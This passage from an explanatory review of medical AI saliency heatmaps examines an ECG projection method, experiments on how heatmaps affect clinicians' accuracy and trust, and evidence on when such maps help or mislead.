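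The Dice score also rewards a map that highlights everything. If the experts marked 39% of the path, highlighting all of it would score 2 × 0.39 / (1 + 0.39) = 0.56. Dobiczek and colleagues recognise that a threshold near zero treats the whole signal as relevant, but they don't give the score for a fully highlighted map. The rank correlations don't depend on a threshold, and all three are low.

The projected maps overlapped the experts' marks better when the diagnoses differed (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). The researchers take this as a sign that the map locates the disease even when the classifier fails, and they recommend using it to check what a failing model focused on. However, it also means that good overlap did not indicate a correct diagnosis. The groups were small. Judging from the averages, the diagnoses differed in more than two-thirds of the 20 recordings, which is surprising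 for a network that was 83% accurate in its main test.

### Is a smoother map a truer one?

When drawn on the leads, the saliency values dropped sharply wherever the signal crossed zero and were weak over long, low waves such as the T wave, as one would expect from a method that multiplies by the size of the signal. Dobiczek and colleagues write that projection onto the path "masks these inconsistencies" and shows the clinician a cohesive region. They count this as an advantage and describe the projection as a noise filter.

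This is an advantage when the projection removes an artefact, but it can also remove real differences between leads. A dip at the zero line is probably an artefact of the method, and summing over twelve leads can fill it in because the leads seldom all cross zero at the same moment. But opposite contributions from different leads also cancel in the sum. Suppose that at one moment lead III contributes +0.6 towards "abnormal", lead V3 contributes −0.6 and the others contribute nothing, so the total is 0. At another moment each of the twelve leads contributes +0.05, and the total is 0.6. The path is coloured at the second moment and blank at the first, although the first contains the strongest evidence from any single lead.

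The paper's main example is a left anterior fascicular block, for which the doctor in the *SIM-ECG* study cited signs in particular leads. The map on the leads is strongest in III and V3 and negligible in aVR. The map on the path loses those differences and shows only a bright stretch at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. It is easier to read but less related to how a cardiologist recognises the block.

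The projected map also explains a different network from the one trained on the paths. The path-trained network's own map was brightest in the first 25 milliseconds, which the researchers call an error because nothing there is abnormal. But if the network did rely on those milliseconds, its map was faithful, and replacing it with a more plausible one would hide a fault in the network.

The results of Arends and colleagues suggest that a heatmap's smoothness does not indicate how faithful it is. SmoothGrad, which reduces noise by averaging, was the best of the 12 methods at finding the parts of the ECG their networks needed, although its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after randomisation. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth because they come from a coarse layer of the network, was the worst.

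Dobiczek and colleagues could test whether the CineECG projection removes noise or evidence, using the network and recordings they already have. They would remove parts of the twelve-lead signal in the order given by the original map, then in the order given by the projected map, removing the same amount each time. If the network's accuracy fell faster with the projected order, the projection would have removed noise, and if it fell more slowly, the projection would have removed some of the evidence.

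## What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

Dobiczek and colleagues hoped that a smoother ECG map would be more useful to doctors. Experiments on clinicians' decisions can test this, but they have to measure separately how far clinicians trust the AI, how accurate they are when it is right, and how accurate they are when it is wrong. An average over all cases can hide serious harm, because a clinician who accepts every suggestion will score well if the AI is usually right, but will repeat all of its errors.

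### A biased model and a revealing heatmap

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes the experiment. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reported. Each clinician saw nine cases, two of them without any AI.

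Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. HealthDay reported how this changed:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
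| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps increased the standard model's benefit by 1.5 points. They reduced the eleven-point loss caused by the biased model by only about two points, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The result is worrying because the heatmaps did reveal the fault. In one example, the map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. By the definitions used for the chest-drain example, this map was faithful but implausible, so clinicians should have been able to see that something was wrong. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased, so many may have had no reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning. The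 researchers suggested that clinicians may need more training with such explanations, and that text might work better than images.

### Boxes with right and wrong advice

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was correct for six cases and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the advice, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

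When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also spent about four seconds less per case considering the advice, and they came to agree with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful physicians rated the advice.

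Taken at face value, these figures mean that boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice is correct and lower it by 2.5 points when the advice is wrong. Boxes would therefore raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, even if they made its errors slightly more dangerous.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, and the physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. It therefore can't show how many of the physicians who erred were misled and how many would have erred anyway. The boxes were also tidier than real heatmaps because experts drew them.

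### Radiographers and a poor model

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed participants the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, whereas many studies show both together. The 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each judged whether three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21, showed an abnormality. They answered again after seeing a GradCAM heatmap, and once more after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

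| Average accuracy (%) | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| All examinations | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The heatmap did not improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right and slightly lowered it when the AI was wrong. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after clinicians saw the heatmap, a statistically significant drop, and rose to 72% after they saw the diagnosis.

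The diagnosis seems to have helped participants far more than the heatmaps did. But they judged the heatmaps image by image and saw the diagnosis only after viewing every image in the examination, which may have helped by itself. Without help, they were also barely better than chance. Many used unsuitable screens, including 43% who took part on a mobile phone.

Students said that the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases and radiographers in 14.3%. By the end, average trust in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, though 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating. Lower trust was the right response, because the model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. Although the students became more sceptical of the AI overall, their accuracy when it was wrong still fell by 9.6 points between their first and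 last answers.

### What a map adds to a prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies used heatmaps or similar methods that mark the important parts of an image. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
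|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong AI predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. The two with good results used formats designed for that purpose, one of which presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. The evidence on trust and decisions is also weaker than the counts suggest. Almost two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Many of the studies of decisions compared working alone to working with an AI and its explanation, so the gain may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

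A study of 35 neurosurgeons tested AI predictions with and without heatmaps. The neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind prompted by the explanations were wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest form of AI advice.

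Larger and more realistic tests had similar results. Among 92 radiologists making 2,760 decisions on mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, though researchers had designed these heatmaps by hand. In 2020, 45 physicians in an emergency department received an AI's predictions with GradCAM maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19. The review reports that the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

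Some explanations have helped clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored an average of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations, a statistically significant difference. The score averages the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless spots they recognised. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The researchers modelled the explanations on a dermatologist's, so the gain can't be credited to a plain heatmap.

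*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) offers tentative evidence that explanations can have the most desirable effect, raising confidence when the AI is right and lowering it when the AI is wrong. Participants looked at patients' faces for signs of genetic syndromes, and some received explanations as well as predictions. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. When it was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. However, the standard errors were large, and the researchers call for a bigger study.

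### ECG readers

There is much less evidence on ECGs. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed GradCAM maps to two physicians with experience mainly in general and internal medicine. The maps came from a network that predicted patients' sex from their ECGs with 74% accuracy. Most maps highlighted different parts of the QRS complex from beat to beat, but the physicians expected the same part to be highlighted every time. The physicians could not link the colours to any feature of the waves, and their confidence in the network fell.

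Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians couldn't check the maps against their own knowledge. The study also didn't measure diagnostic decisions. It shows that a heatmap can lower trust as well as raise it, but two opinions about one network are weak evidence for anything more.

Cabitza (2023) measured accuracy in two studies, one of 44 ECG readers with 20 cases and one of 12 radiologists with 240 knee MRI scans. AI support helped, but adding explanations had no effect or made results worse, which Cabitza calls a "white-box paradox". *Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), a questionnaire study of 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading ECGs with AI support, found that trust, the perceived quality of the explanations and the tendency to leave the decision to the machine were correlated. Both findings concern explanations in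 general and may not hold for heatmaps.

Clinicians who use ECG heatmaps often treat them as reassurance, according to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*. They find the maps somewhat helpful for their confidence in the AI but seldom change a patient's treatment because of them.

### How a plausible map raises trust but not safety

A heatmap can change a doctor's accuracy by making the AI's advice more persuasive, even if the map contains no information about whether the AI is right. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of X-rays correctly, an AI reads 80% correctly, and the doctor is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. Without a heatmap, the doctor accepts the AI's advice half the time and otherwise relies on their own reading, which gives 75% accuracy. The heatmaps always highlight a sensible part of the lung, so with them the doctor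 accepts the advice 80% of the time, and accuracy rises to 78%.

| The doctor's accuracy | Accepts 50% of the advice | Accepts 80% of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 35% | 14% |
| All X-rays | 75% | 78% |

With the maps, trust and average accuracy both rise, but the doctor catches far fewer of the AI's errors. Reporting only trust and average accuracy would therefore make the maps look successful. If the AI were right on only 60% of X-rays, the same change in behaviour would lower average accuracy from 65% to 62%.

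Heatmaps would have to look different when the AI is wrong to protect doctors from its errors. If an AI were right 80% of the time, and sensible-looking maps came with 90% of its correct predictions but only 30% of its wrong ones, an odd map would lower the chance that the AI is right to 36%. The doctor would then do better to ignore its advice. Ozek and colleagues' maps hardly differed between correct detections and false alarms, so they could not have helped doctors spot errors this way.

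Clinicians may also miss signs in an explanation that the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, and a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. The image itself may not reveal a problem either, since two radiologists could not reliably identify X-rays that researchers had altered to fool a classifier.

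Explanations can mislead people even when the advice is right. Cabitza and Natali (2024) paired correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations, which influenced participants through what they call a "halo" effect. Logic puzzles are far from clinical work, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports a related pattern of over-reliance among clinicians, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

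### Cross-attention maps from diffusion models

None of these experiments showed clinicians a cross-attention map from a diffusion model. The review by Ud Din and colleagues, which covers studies up to November 2025, lists 33 explanation methods. Two studies used maps of a network's attention weights, and none used a diffusion model's cross-attention maps. The two radiologists who rated the prompt-tuned X-ray maps did not use them to make diagnoses. There is therefore no direct evidence here that these maps improve or harm clinicians' decisions.

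The heatmap experiments suggest a risk in combining a diffusion model with a classifier. A hospital might do this because a diffusion model makes no diagnosis when it runs on a real X-ray. If the classifier outputs "pneumothorax", the diffusion model would draw the map for that word. The map would not depend on the classifier's evidence, and after rescaling it would have a bright area even in a healthy patient. A false alarm could therefore come with a map about as convincing as that of a correct diagnosis.

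A trial could test for this by giving one group of doctors no map, another the patient's own map, and a third the average map for the disease. It would need enough wrong diagnoses to measure accuracy on them separately. If the average map raised trust and accuracy as much as the patient's own, the benefit would not come from anything the model had found in the patient.

### Reasons to show a map anyway

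A map can help in several ways without explaining a prediction, most simply by directing the eye to the right place. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a study in which doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better with AI annotations. Radiologists improved only slightly, presumably because they needed less help. The advice in that study was correct, so the results don't show the risk of wrong advice.

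Today's diffusion maps work best on the findings doctors need the least help with. The unmodified X-ray generator did well on enlarged hearts, which are hard to overlook, but no better than chance on pneumothorax, which can be subtle. A good test would also measure what doctors do after seeing a map. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), for example, doctors judged 20 X-rays, then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan.

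A map could also link a written report to the image, so that a doctor or patient could select "small left effusion" and see the area it describes. The radiologist has already made the diagnosis, so the map only has to locate the finding, which is what phrase grounding measures. But if the radiologist wrote "left" when the fluid was on the right, a map that follows the words would highlight the left lung and appear to confirm the mistake. A map that stayed weak there would expose the error, which is a practical reason to test maps with "left" and "right" swapped.

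Teaching is a safer setting because a teacher can check every map before students see it. A synthetic ECG with a highlighted PVC could show a beginner what to look for, if a cardiologist had confirmed both the beat and the highlighting. For X-rays, the boxes that radiologists drew for MS-CXR already serve this purpose. Maps would add most for findings without such boxes, but nobody has checked the maps for those findings. The trials described above measured only diagnosis, so the case for using maps in teaching or in reading reports rests on reasoning rather than trial evidence.

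The last use, spotting a model that relies on a marker or a tube, does require a faithful map. The Michigan experiment suggests that clinicians often miss such signs when they see one patient at a time. Developers are better placed to spot them because they can compare hundreds of maps. One map that highlights a chest drain might be a coincidence, but if 30 of 100 pneumothorax maps do, the developer has a clear reason to investigate. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the main contributors to a model's predictions across correct detections, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears.

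Some shortcuts that models use have no location that a heatmap could highlight. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that models for pneumonia and COVID-19 have relied on signs that a portable machine took the X-ray, or on the way a particular hospital takes its images, and such signs can be spread over the whole picture. The review also warns doctors against believing whichever map fits their own view when two methods highlight different areas. It advises them to report the discrepancy to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and to reach their own judgement without relying on either map.
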